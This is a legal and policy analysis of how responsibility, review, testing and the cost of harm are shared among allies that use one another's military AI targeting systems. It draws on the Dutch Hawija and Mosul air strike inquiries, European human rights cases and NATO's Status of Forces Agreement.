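*Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014) is closer to country C's position. A Dutch lieutenant fired at a car at a checkpoint in southern Iraq in 2004, and a passenger died. The Dutch troops served in a division under British command, and the Netherlands argued that it wasn't the country with authority there. The court found that the Netherlands had kept full command of its troops and hadn't placed them at Britain's disposal. It held the Netherlands responsible for failing to investigate the death properly.

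Country C therefore couldn't count on the alliance's command structure to protect it. But the troops in *Al-Jedda* controlled a cell and those in *Jaloud* controlled a checkpoint, while an air strike doesn't involve that kind of control. In *Banković* (2001), the court refused to hear a claim about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade because the victims weren't within the jurisdiction of the countries that bombed them. The farm workers' families could lose for the same reason.

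Victims' families might do better by complaining about the investigation afterwards. In 2009 a German colonel at Kunduz in Afghanistan ordered American jets to bomb two stolen fuel tankers, killing many civilians. No AI was involved, but this is the closest real case to an officer from one country directing another's aircraft. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights agreed to examine Germany's investigation of the strike and found it adequate.

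### Judging a country that isn't in court

The farm workers' country, country D, could try to bring a case before the International Court of Justice. That court hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so country D could not sue NATO itself there.

Suppose country A has accepted the court's jurisdiction but B and C haven't, and country D sues A for aiding a breach. To decide the case, the judges would first have to find that B or C acted unlawfully, without hearing from either. The court declines such cases under the Monetary Gold principle, named after a 1954 case about gold taken from Rome during the Second World War. The principle is frustrating for victims, but it is fair to a country that would otherwise be condemned in its absence.

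It doesn't protect every country that shared in a decision. Nauru sued only Australia over phosphate lands, although Australia had administered the island on behalf of Britain and New Zealand too. The court rejected Australia's argument that the other two had to be parties to the case. According to the International Law Commission, Australia settled for the full amount of Nauru's claim, and Britain and New Zealand later agreed to contribute.

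Country D could likewise sue country C alone for C's own failure to take precautions, if C had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Country D could probably also sue country A alone for failing to warn, if a duty to warn exists. Only the claim about aid requires the court to find first that an absent country did wrong. If the court declines to rule on that claim, it hasn't cleared country A, and country D can still protest or negotiate.

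### Why the officer is probably not a criminal

State responsibility usually leads to an apology or compensation, but criminal liability can send a person to prison, so a prosecutor has to prove what that person did and knew. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the prosecutor generally has to show that the accused meant to attack them, though some courts have accepted recklessness. Country B's officer thought she was approving a strike on rockets. Her carelessness may be enough for state responsibility, but she is very unlikely to be a war criminal. German prosecutors closed their case against the colonel at Kunduz because he had believed that only insurgents were at the tankers.

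In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that such software is creating an "accountability chasm". Their case study is the war in Gaza, including two Israeli decision-support systems, Lavender and Gospel. Some lawyers want strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind, but Scharf and Bazzy would prefer judges to adapt two existing doctrines, command responsibility and accessory liability.

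Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. In its current form, it doesn't fit the shed case, because no subordinate committed a crime and software can't commit one. A joint command adds another problem, because the official in country A who knew about the dates had no authority over country B's officer, and the officer's commander, who had that authority, didn't know about them. Accessory liability would suit the official better because it doesn't require command, but it still requires a crime that the official assisted.

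### Does AI create a responsibility gap?

The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the current worry that teams of people and AI distribute agency in ways that obscure who is responsible. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) goes further. It argues that responsibility is split among algorithm designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders, so that perhaps none of them is fully responsible for the result, and that governments can use this to evade blame.

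The usual answer is that a state keeps its duties whatever tool it uses. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) accepts that some military AI makes it conceptually harder to hold individuals responsible, but argues that it raises no unique problem for the responsibility of states. The difficulties that do exist come mostly from the law's older uncertainty about honest mistakes.

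This reply is convincing when only one country is involved. Suppose country B had written the software, approved the target and flown the aircraft. The law treats a state as a unit, so the engineer's error, the officer's haste and the pilot's bombing would all count as country B's conduct, even if no single person was fully responsible for the result. In a 1999 case that didn't involve AI, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign, after American intelligence had put the wrong building on the target list. The United States paid compensation to China, although nobody faced criminal charges.

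In the joint headquarters, the split that worries the critics also occurs between countries. Country A knew about the fault, country B's officer made the decision and country C had the aircraft. Each country answers for its own conduct, and nobody can simply add country A's knowledge to country B's decision and hold one of them responsible for the whole. AI didn't create this gap, since an ally's faulty map could cause the same trouble. But the AI system changes with every software update and, unlike most maps, depends on engineers in another country to explain its faults.

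Legal scholars have written too little about this situation. Boutin observes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that most debate has concerned autonomous weapons rather than other military uses of AI. *Shared Responsibility*, a policy article in The National Interest rather than a legal study, raises the question of how coalitions will cope when different countries' systems pass results to each other's operators.

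Boutin would extend responsibility back to the design stage, so that a state answers for failing to build its legal obligations into a system's development. In the shed case, country A's update might then breach its obligations even if nobody in the headquarters did anything wrong. The argument would be strongest if country A had skipped a test that would have caught the fault, and weaker if competent testers had missed it despite taking care.

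AI probably makes the biggest difference to proof. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) argues that opaque algorithms make it extremely difficult to prove that a state explicitly directed a violation. That passage concerns states that support armed groups. Country D has an easier task because the officer and the pilot were already state organs, but it would normally still have to prove the breach, and other countries would hold the evidence. The alliance's logs might show which picture the officer opened. Only country A's records would show when its officials learned that the underlying date was wrong.

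## What did the Hawija air strike show about relying on an ally's targeting process?

The Netherlands has already had to investigate a deadly strike for which an ally held much of the evidence. Late on 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s from a US-led coalition took off to bomb an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives stored there blew up, and at least 70 civilians died. *Committee Sorgdrager*, by PAX, a peace organisation that did research in the town, puts the toll at 85 or more.

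In the Hawija strike, the Dutch relied on an American targeting process much as a receiving partner now relies on American software, and they have published an unusual amount about what went wrong. The strike is not evidence of an AI failure, because it happened two years before Project Maven began and the Dutch investigations describe the work of human analysts, planners and commanders. Most of the detail comes from the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), a commission of inquiry set up in 2020 and usually called the Sorgdrager Commission after its chair, Winnie Sorgdrager.

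### Five months of American work

American analysts located the factory in December 2014, and a targeting cell in Virginia watched it more closely from March. The CIA confirmed the target using four human sources, but noted that a strike could cause collateral damage because the factory was next to a residential neighbourhood. Some of the other evidence was thin. Thirteen image scans between December and April showed activity at the site only three times. Images from April and May yielded about six detections of homemade explosives, with no quantity given. The commission couldn't establish how long the analysts had observed the area or what they had learned about civilians' routines there.

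Planners at US Central Command and the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar estimated the collateral damage. Their first plan, for five bombs in the 500-pound class, apparently rated "5 High", which meant a risk of civilian deaths. The coalition's limit was zero civilian deaths, so the planners switched to one bomb of that class and five lighter ones. This lowered the rating to "5 Low", which meant they expected damage to nearby buildings but no civilian deaths if the strike took place at night.

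That estimate of zero covered only the effects of the bombs themselves. American doctrine left the commander to consider secondary explosions using knowledge and experience. The heavy bomb was a dud, and the enormous explosion came as soon as the first lighter bomb hit. Choosing lighter bombs had done little to reduce the main danger, the explosives inside the building.

The rating, an American estimate, also determined whether anyone in The Hague would consider the target before the strike. The Dutch red card holders, the officers who could withhold Dutch aircraft, had authority to accept a "5 Low" strike themselves. For a "5 High" strike, they had to refuse or consult their superiors.

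Lieutenant General Terry, the American who commanded the coalition's operation, approved the target on 29 May and wanted the strike as soon as possible. Iraqi commanders approved it too. The formal request reached the Dutch on 31 May, two days before the attack. Only the Dutch and the Americans had the lighter bombs, and the Americans were using theirs in Syria.

### What the Dutch could check

The two red card holders in Qatar were pilots. The Netherlands doesn't belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so the pilots saw only some of the intelligence, occasionally by looking over an American colleague's shoulder. They had no lawyer with them and no specialist who could judge the quality of intelligence on a target. The Dutch lawyer was with the F-16s in Jordan and moved to Qatar in late June, after the strike.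 According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), the Dutch military had anticipated this problem and written doctrine for it in late 2014, but changed nothing in practice.

A specialist might also have had trouble getting answers. The senior Dutch representative at Central Command told the Sorgdrager Commission that "intel was intel and we trusted each other", and described a working agreement not to criticise or question partners' intelligence.

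The red card holders did make one useful change. The Americans had planned the attack for 21:00, when people in Hawija would be outside to escape the heat and worshippers might be walking home from a mosque through the industrial area. The Dutch refused to fly at that hour. The American planner objected because a tanker aircraft would have to be rescheduled, then agreed to 23:58. The red card holders could judge this risk from people's habits on hot evenings, without secret intelligence.

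The CIA's warning about the neighbourhood seems never to have reached them. One red card holder believed there were no homes within a few hundred metres, and couldn't remember anyone mentioning the CIA in a discussion of any target. The pilots knew they were attacking a populated area, but their target package didn't show where the residential districts were.

An ally outside the American system could refuse a strike. Denmark sent a red card holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer to Qatar from the start. A Danish officer told the commission that when the Danes turned down missions, it was usually because the intelligence officer had found the intelligence too poor. Airwars has learned that at least one other ally refused the Hawija strike based on the available intelligence.

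It is less clear that a better Dutch team would have done so. The Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025) points out that the commission didn't conclude that the outcome would have been different. The intelligence agencies had not noticed how much explosive was in the building, so nobody could have given the Dutch the right figure. But an intelligence officer could have asked how much explosive the six detections represented. If nobody knew, that would have been a good reason to hesitate before striking a bomb factory close to people's homes.

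### The state's defence

The Dutch state maintains that the factory was a lawful target and the attack complied with the law of war. It argues that the explosion was far larger than anyone could have expected from the intelligence. The pilots had never seen such an explosion, and the secondary explosions on similar earlier missions had been small. An American investigation also found that the commanders had met their legal obligations.

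This is a serious defence, since car bombs from Hawija could have killed many people elsewhere in Iraq. It is weaker on surprise, because the cabinet acknowledges that the coalition and the Netherlands knew the building held explosives and that a secondary explosion was possible. Only the size of the explosion was a surprise. The commission concluded that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk. It left the question of lawfulness to the courts, where victims and relatives had brought a civil case against the state.

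### Who reported the deaths?

Within hours of the strike, the Dutch detachment commander phoned the defence ministry to say that civilians might well have died. But the pilots' report listed "NO" for collateral damage or civilian casualties under each of the six bombs, though it also mentioned damage around the target. On 23 June the government told parliament that, as far as it knew, Dutch air strikes in Iraq had caused no civilian casualties. Parliament didn't get a detailed account until November 2019. The minister at the time of the strike also wrongly told MPs that the pilot could have aborted the mission, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

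The commission criticised the detachment commander for leaving his suspicion out of the formal after-action report, but a later inquiry cleared him. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2026) explains that the investigators read more than 500 of these reports and found a suspicion of civilian casualties in only one, because officers recorded only what somebody had directly established. That seems fair to the commander, but it makes the reports look less reliable. A reader in The Hague could easily take "no" to mean that no civilians had died, when it meant only that nobody had proof.

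The Americans investigated the strike for the coalition. The red card holders told the commission that the Netherlands had also wanted to investigate but lacked the necessary intelligence sources. The Netherlands, which dropped the bombs, therefore depended on its ally both to choose the target and to find out what damage the strike had done.

The commission called the compensation "too late and too little". From 2020 the Netherlands spent €4,424,855 on two community projects in Hawija, which repaired infrastructure and cleared rubble. The cabinet says that after ten years it is almost impossible to establish who lost what, but Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* says that residents and local organisations have plenty of evidence, which the ministry hasn't consulted. The defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, apologised in Hawija in January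 2026 and promised further projects.

### The reforms of March 2025

The Dutch cabinet accepted that it had relied entirely on American intelligence and had taken more risk than necessary in how it staffed the headquarters. In future air operations, a national approval team with at least legal and intelligence expertise will have to consent to each strike. The Netherlands had already used such a team in its second deployment against Islamic State, in 2018. If possible, the team will work where the relevant information comes together, and targeting specialists at home can help it assess intelligence.

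If a red card holder is still reviewing a strike when the aircraft is due to leave, the strike can go ahead because nobody has stopped it. The new rule requires consent, so the strike can't go ahead until it is approved. That is safer for civilians near the target but could be worse for troops who need urgent help.

The cabinet also promised to tell parliament its actual "intelligence position" before a mission. If the Netherlands can't place its own people in the targeting process or see enough of its partners' intelligence, the government will have to weigh that risk and disclose it. The defence ministry wants a letter of intent with its usual allies, listing what they should agree on before an operation, such as how to share intelligence and handle reports of civilian deaths.

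But the cabinet refused to make access to classified information a condition of joining a coalition, since that would rule out almost every coalition. The cabinet is probably right about that, so even a well-staffed approval team may have to judge targets on partial evidence.

### Mosul, 2016

A second Dutch investigation suggests that much can still go wrong even with more experts in place. On 22 March 2016, Dutch F-16s bombed a building on the University of Mosul campus that the coalition had identified as an Islamic State headquarters. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026) concludes that the attack most probably killed seven civilians from two families.

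By then the Dutch lawyer was in Qatar, and the red card holder consulted the lawyer and Dutch intelligence staff before accepting the target. They found no gaps in the target package, which resembled earlier ones. But the coalition had last updated its intelligence on 1 February, seven weeks before the strike, and had estimated collateral damage the same day. It had also treated two adjoining buildings as one target, though there was probably a wall between them. The investigators judged the building a legitimate target based on the information available in 2016, but not based on what they know now.

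Just Security notes that seven-week-old intelligence was within the coalition's limit, which remains classified. A lawyer could therefore have checked the date and found nothing wrong. The ministry's investigators recommend weighing the age of intelligence before each strike. This would help only if the approval team treated the limit as a maximum and asked what might have changed since the intelligence was collected.

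The two allies still disagree about whether the strike killed civilians. Airwars reported possible civilian deaths to Central Command in 2017. The command judged the report "non-credible" and, as usual with that verdict, didn't tell the Netherlands. The Dutch began their investigation in 2023, after journalists traced the strike to them. Investigators visited the site, interviewed witnesses and relatives, and sent their main findings to the Americans. Central Command kept its verdict in September 2025. Just Security reported that the reason was a lack of information. In March 2026 the Dutch ministry acknowledged the deaths, apologised and offered payments to the next of kin.

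The Dutch conclusion looks better supported, because aerial images often miss people under rubble. Just Security cites an internal American review of 21 cases, in 19 of which aerial video had missed civilian casualties that investigators later found on the ground. Those cases may not be typical, but they are a good reason not to treat footage that shows no casualties as proof that nobody died.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

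The clearest lesson of Hawija is that a reassuring number can leave out a serious risk. The collateral damage estimate of zero did not account for the explosives in the building. A detection model might likewise label a building a bomb factory with 95% confidence, but that figure would not measure how much explosive was inside or show who was sleeping next door. If a partner's software also produced the collateral damage rating, its output would in effect determine how senior an officer had to review the strike.

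Time would also be a problem with AI. The Dutch were able to move an attack by three hours when they had two days, but an AI-assisted headquarters could send its requests with minutes to spare, too little time for a lawyer and an intelligence officer to do much. Software might have helped with both strikes, though. A shared map could have kept the CIA's warning attached to the Hawija target, if disclosure rules allowed, or flagged the Mosul intelligence as seven weeks old. Someone would still have had to act on the flag, and people reportedly ignored such alerts at Minab.

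AI could also weaken a coalition safeguard. The Dutch representative at Central Command recalled a rule that a target needed at least three separate intelligence sources. If one company trained the models that interpret drone video, satellite pictures and radar images, the same mistake could affect all three seemingly separate sources.

The disagreement over Mosul also matters for test results. A programme that measured its errors using Central Command's findings would count this strike as one without civilian deaths. The procuring partner could then in good faith report a lower error rate than its ally's evidence supports, and developers who trained a new model on those records would be training it to treat the target as a good one.

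The comparison is weakest on whether an ally can find out the reasons for a judgment. An American analyst judged that the warehouses in Hawija were a car-bomb factory, and an ally could in principle have asked that analyst why. With a model's output, there may be no reasons that anyone can recover. A language model will readily generate an explanation, but it may not describe what produced the answer.

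In practice the Dutch had agreed not to ask, and people's memories proved unreliable. Years later, the liaison officer and both red card holders each told the Sorgdrager Commission that one of the others had attended the first meeting about Hawija. With an AI model, investigators can at least run the same picture through it again with one detail removed and see whether the label changes. But they need the original picture and the exact version of the model, and at Hawija the Americans would have held the equivalent records.

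## How can partners share control, testing and the cost of harm?

An ally that relies on another country's AI can refuse to take part in a strike but has little evidence to judge by, like the Dutch officers who reviewed the Hawija strike. Countries have fairly good rules for such refusals but much weaker arrangements for sharing test results. NATO's main agreement on splitting the cost of accidents hardly covers war.

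### Caveats, vetoes and data permissions

A government might use a national caveat to bar its aircraft from bombing inside a city. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), national guidance on targets "will always remain a sovereign right". Countries should tell NATO about their caveats as early as possible and explain who must approve targets for their aircraft. A national representative in the headquarters can veto the country's part in a strike, or refer the target to the capital if the representative lacks the authority to decide.

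This representative is the red card holder, though the 2021 doctrine replaced that term with "national approval authority". *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) describes how whole teams have grown up around the role over two decades of air campaigns. An American headquarters assigns a jet to a target, but the team from the jet's country must approve the attack first. According to Utrecht University, the team considers whether it is allowed to strike the target, whether it wants to, and whether it can with the weapons available. It may therefore turn down a lawful target for political reasons.

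A country can also have a say over targets on its own territory. NATO needs the host country's consent for all its targeting there.

A country usually controls how its data is used by setting limits in advance, with labels such as the tag that keeps a commercial image off MSS NATO's targeting screens. The doctrine's rules on national approval concern a country's forces and weapons, and they describe no separate veto for a country that contributed only a drone video to a strike.

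### Can reviewers keep up?

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each target can review six an hour, or 144 a day without a break. To review all 1,000 in a day, a headquarters would need seven reviewers on duty at all times, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If a lawyer and an intelligence officer also each spent ten minutes on every target, the headquarters would need 63 people.

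The first day was exceptional. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor (2026). Breaking Defense reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages 342 a day, or about one every four minutes, a rate three reviewers on duty could handle.

But each country reviews only actions that involve its own forces, territory or data. If country B flew 5% of the strikes, it would have 50 to review on a day with 1,000 targets, a little over eight hours' work for one person. On an average day it would have 17, which would take less than three hours. National review is therefore still possible in a fast campaign for a country that flies a small share of the missions.

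Requests don't arrive evenly, however. If 12 come in together, a single reviewer finishes the last one two hours later, and a mobile launcher may have left by then. Country B would need extra reviewers for the busiest hour of the day, and they would have little to do at most other times.

Allies can also review preplanned targets weeks before an attack. Such targets made up a good part of the first day's strikes on Iran. But the intelligence can go out of date in the meantime, as it did at Mosul. A sensible compromise would be a full review in advance and a short check just before the attack. If the software showed the reviewer only what had changed since the full review, the short check might well fit into 86 seconds.

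A country defending its own territory would probably have more targets to approve. If NATO were fighting in Estonia, many of the targets could be on Estonian soil, and Estonia might have to consent to hundreds a day, so it would probably have to agree in advance to whole areas or types of target.

Reviewing every use of data would be harder still. If data from country B's drones contributed to half of the 1,000 targets, country B would need four reviewers on duty around the clock, even if none of its aircraft took part. Labels are much more practical because they take no time during the battle, but whoever attaches a label has to guess how other countries will use the data.

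Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quotes him in a report on decision-support systems. In a joint command, it also matters which country those humans answer to.

### Can software enforce a caveat?

Software could apply some caveats much faster than people can. Suppose country B lets its jets attack only if the newest picture of the target is less than 48 hours old, the estimate of civilian deaths is zero, and the weapon isn't a cluster munition. Before the targeting system ranks the available aircraft, a filter checks these conditions and removes country B's jets from the list if any isn't met.

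*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more ambitious version, in which software checks machine-readable legal limits at the moment an AI system acts. The paper discusses writing a military mission plan in this form. It separates deterministic clauses, which a computer can apply mechanically, from clauses that need semantic evaluation because their wording must be interpreted. It lists defence use as one limit of its design and empirical validation as one open question, so the idea is some way from being ready for use in a headquarters.

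Country B's filter would have allowed the hypothetical strike on the riverside shed, because country A's faulty update had put yesterday's date on a seven-week-old picture. The limit on civilian deaths wouldn't have stopped the Hawija strike either, since the official estimate was zero. In both cases the filter would have worked as intended, but the data was wrong or left out the main danger.

Some of that data may come from the same ally as the AI. When NATO published its doctrine in 2021, its shared targeting database drew mainly on an American one. An officer who checks an American AI's recommendation against that database could be relying on the same American data that the recommendation was based on.

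Programmers also have to decide what the filter does when nobody is sure what a building is. Under the NATO doctrine, a normally civilian object is presumed not to be contributing to military action if there is doubt. The United States recorded a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption. The Pentagon moved closer to NATO's position when it revised its law of war manual in 2023, but software needs an exact setting. If one ally's version keeps unidentified buildings on the target list and another's removes them, officers will see different targets on the same map.

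Country B should write the tests for its own filter, because it knows what it meant by the caveat. Somebody other than the programmer should run them. Country B could invent 200 targets, half of which the filter should block, and put them through the whole system after every update. To catch the fault in the dates, a tester would have to import an old picture and check the date on the screen. A test of the filter alone would have found nothing wrong. NATO has not published a procedure for this kind of check or named anyone to do it.

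Applying a caveat such as "no strikes on thin intelligence" takes judgement. A language model could try to apply it, but then country B would have to test that model too. It seems safest to let software refuse on a country's behalf but never consent. Troops under fire would sometimes have to wait for help while an officer overrides a mistaken refusal, so the officer needs to be awake and close by.

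### Existing agreements on testing

Allies have long accepted some of each other's technical checks. Under STANAG 4107, a NATO quality assurance standard, one country's inspectors can check a supplier for another country that is buying from it. They examine how the company controls its production, which reveals little about how often a detection model mistakes a crane for a rocket launcher.

American law also lets the Pentagon make agreements with allies to use each other's test facilities. This could help a great deal with AI, because a Canadian team could test American software at an American site without the United States handing it over. But permission to use a test range doesn't give an ally the right to see the results of American tests. The Pentagon's operational test office, which has managed the programme, has had far fewer staff since the cuts of 2025.

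Defence officials have used the AI Partnership for Defense to compare their policies on responsible AI, data and training. The Pentagon launched it in 2020 with 12 other countries, and it later grew to 16 members. It has not published any agreement to exchange test results, and there is little public record of its recent work.

Partners can also work together through research. NATO's Science and Technology Organization brings together scientists from interested members to study shared problems, including military uses of AI. These groups can develop good test methods, and a small country can learn a lot by sending one capable scientist. But taking part doesn't oblige a government to let others inspect the software its forces use, or to accept another government's findings about it.

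### What happened to the Political Declaration?

The United States unveiled the Political Declaration, a set of non-binding guidelines on military AI, in The Hague in February 2023. By 1 November that year, 32 countries had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The US State Department's text, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, calls on governments to test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life, but it doesn't call on them to share the results with each other.

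Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 161 participants from 60 countries attended the March 2024 meeting, and that 54 countries had by then endorsed the declaration on responsible military use of AI. The delegates picked five countries to lead a year of further work, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The United States and Bahrain took assurance, including testing and safeguards; Canada and Portugal took personnel training; and Austria took oversight, including legal reviews, according to GovConExec.

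The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Governments can still follow the declaration, but the assurance group, which was the most useful to receiving partners, lost the United States, its co-leader with the most AI to test. Perry World House (2026) describes the United States as moving more broadly from multilateral leadership to a more isolationist approach. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported.

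Other countries have carried on through REAIM, a series of summits on military AI. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, signed the final declaration, but the United States and China did not. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* gives a similar explanation, that countries find it hard to commit to shared principles when they are unsure of their relations with the great powers.

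The text REAIM agreed in Spain calls for governments to test systems robustly, link each system to the uses they have tested it for, keep audit trails and have ways of reporting incidents. Its provisions on sharing information between countries are much more cautious. Governments may voluntarily exchange policies and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, where national security allows, but the text doesn't list test results or incident reports among the things they may share.

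An agreement with Washington on testing is still possible. When the United States opposed the UN resolution, it objected to a "global governance regime" that might constrain its forces. A technical arrangement between two defence ministries is very different, and Canada could propose one for NORAD without asking the Americans to endorse any international principles.

### What should a testing agreement contain?

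No public agreement gives a receiving partner everything it needs to judge an inherited AI system. A useful agreement would cover evidence, local trials, software changes, incidents and the right to stop using the system. The deadlines suggested here are illustrative.

The procuring partner would give its allies the rates of missed targets and false alarms for each task, along with the test design, operating context and version tested. It wouldn't have to hand over training data or model weights. If a result was too sensitive to send abroad, a few cleared experts from each ally could read it in a secure room and tell their governments whether it supported the intended use.

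Each receiving partner would also have the right to test the system on its own pictures and reports, which is particularly valuable for measuring misses. Suppose country B has labelled pictures of 25 launchers and the detector misses one. The true miss rate could be from about 1% to 20%. If four countries pool 100 launchers and the detector misses five, the range narrows to between about 2% and 11%. But pooling can hide a problem. If all five missed launchers came from country B's port, country B should worry about a miss rate of 20% (5 of 25) rather than the group's average of 5%.

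The procuring partner would give 14 days' notice of any new model, new detector or change to the data officers rely on, and describe what had changed. It could install an urgent security fix at once and explain it the next day. The Pentagon wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their release, so the notice period would have to start while American testing was still under way. Allies would then be testing a version that might change again, which is annoying but better than finding out about it once it is in service.

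Every country using the system would receive an incident report within 72 hours of anyone discovering a serious fault. In the version of the shed case where country A knew about the wrong dates for three weeks, this rule would have given country B at least 18 days to warn its officer. The idea is familiar to NATO members, which already have common procedures for investigating accidents to military aircraft. The first report should describe the fault without assigning blame, because people will delay a report that seems to admit guilt.

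A government might not welcome such reports, because once it has received a warning, it can hardly claim ignorance if its forces carry on as before. That is a good reason for the agreement to say who must read the reports.

Finally, a receiving partner could suspend one function for its own forces and keep the rest. For example, country B might stop following the weapon recommendations but keep using the shared map. The headquarters would need to have practised working without the suspended function. Otherwise country B would rarely use its right to suspend, since its officers would be reluctant to slow everyone else down during an operation.

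### Secrecy, cost and the vendor's objections

Secrecy is the most serious objection to sharing test results, because every extra reader increases the risk of a leak. Allies could reduce that risk by sharing results as ranges. An officer deciding whether to rely on a detector may only need to know that it misses between 5% and 10% of launchers in snow, not which paint or netting defeats it. The smaller group of engineers who have to fix the problem would still need the details.

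Cost is one reason for allies to share testing. If ten allies each run 300 different trials of the same model on the same task, and none finds a failure, together they can put the failure rate below about 0.1%, while each alone could only put it below about 1%. The gain disappears if all ten use the same scenarios, or if one of them has a different version of the model. Someone would have to coordinate the trials, but a few full-time staff would cost little compared with the system.

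Britain's AI Model Arena could be a starting point for shared testing. It tests models in realistic missions, with varied data and simulated attacks, but CSIS points out that it is not yet permanent and has no defined process for using its results in checks on systems in service. The ministry could invite allies to bring their own test cases, but it would first have to make sure it could host them at the right level of secrecy.

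Vendors will object, fairly, that outside tests expose their intellectual property and that supporting several versions costs money. But an ally can test a model without seeing its weights, and the agreement could limit support for the old version to a few weeks. A vendor may also worry about a rival reading an unflattering result, so the agreement could keep vendors' names out of anything that circulates widely.

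The contract has to include the vendor's consent, because an agreement between governments doesn't bind a private company. CSIS recommends that Britain write clauses covering rights to data, continuity, portability and disclosure of the supply chain. Those rights should extend to evaluation datasets, which an ally would need to repeat a test. A procuring partner could also add a clause allowing it to share test evidence with named allies. The vendor is most likely to agree to this before the contract is signed, when it still wants the sale.

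In return, allies would test Washington's software at their own expense, in places and languages that American testers have little reason to cover.

### Who pays under NATO's Status of Forces Agreement?

Even well-tested software will sometimes contribute to an accident. Article VIII of the NATO Status of Forces Agreement already divides some of the cost between allies (Government of Canada, *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, 1951). The agreement calls the country that sent the troops the "sending State" and the country where they are located the "receiving State". This section calls the second country the "host" to avoid confusion with a country receiving an AI system.

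If a visiting aircraft on an exercise drops a practice bomb on a farm, the farmer claims against the host government, under the same law that applies to damage by the host's own forces. The host settles the claim and sends the other countries a proposed division of the cost. A country that doesn't reply within two months is treated as having accepted it. This is good for the farmer, who doesn't have to sue a foreign government or work out whose software was to blame.

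If one sending state alone is responsible for €4 million of damage, it pays 75%, or €3 million, and the host pays €1 million. If two sending states are responsible and the host isn't, each sending state pays €1.6 million and the host pays half as much, €0.8 million. If the host is also responsible, all three pay equally, about €1.33 million each.

The 1951 agreement even covers damage that nobody can attribute to a particular country's forces. The countries concerned split the cost equally, except that a host whose forces didn't cause the damage pays the same half share. This rule suits AI surprisingly well, because the injured party can be paid even if the records never show whether the detector, the data or the officer was mainly at fault.

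It is less certain that the country supplying the software would have to contribute. The agreement defines a "force" as military personnel who are in another member's territory on official duties, and an American official who approved a faulty update in Virginia isn't in the host's territory. Country B, whose aircraft dropped the bomb, pays €3 million if that excludes the United States from the calculation, or €1.6 million if the United States counts as a second responsible state.

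Country B could argue that the rule on shared costs applies to any "State" responsible for the damage, not just one with troops present. The United States could reply that the whole paragraph concerns acts of visiting forces. Both readings are plausible. The countries would have to negotiate or take the dispute to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, because the agreement rules out any outside court.

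The agreement assigns the vendor no share of the cost of harm. A Palantir engineer working at a base is neither a soldier nor an employee of an armed service, so isn't part of the force. The agreement also excludes contractual claims, so a government that wants to recover money from the company has to rely on its own contract, which country B may not have.

### What the agreement leaves out

NATO members waive many claims against each other. If country B's jet kills country C's soldiers because of a bad AI recommendation, country C can't claim from country B for their deaths if the soldiers were on official duty. Members also waive claims for damage to equipment used by their armed services if another member's personnel caused it while carrying out NATO duties. A later protocol, published by the NATO-accredited centre MGEOMETOC COE, extends these waivers to NATO headquarters. These rules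 prevent many disputes, but they also mean that a supplier of faulty software may never have to pay for the allied deaths and aircraft losses the software caused.

The rules for sharing costs don't cover harm soldiers cause off duty, for which the sending state decides whether to offer a voluntary payment. They also exclude most property damage from the operation of ships. The largest exclusion is for war damage in hostilities to which the North Atlantic Treaty applies, although the waivers between members remain in force. If an ally bombed an Estonian family's house by mistake while defending Estonia, the family couldn't rely on Article VIII for compensation.

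Most of the remaining cases fall outside the agreement because of where they happened. It applies only to members' home territory and any territories in the North Atlantic area that they have chosen to add. If debris had hit a Canadian house when an American fighter shot down the object over Yukon in 2023, the agreement would probably have covered the damage. It does not cover harm in Hawija or Mosul, which are in Iraq.

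Article VIII does not cover the strike on the school in Minab either. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Even if an ally's drone had supplied the picture, the families would have no claim under Article VIII, and the two governments would have no agreed way to divide a payment. If the Netherlands and the United States had equally split the €4.4 million that the Netherlands spent on projects in Hawija, each would have paid about €2.2 million.

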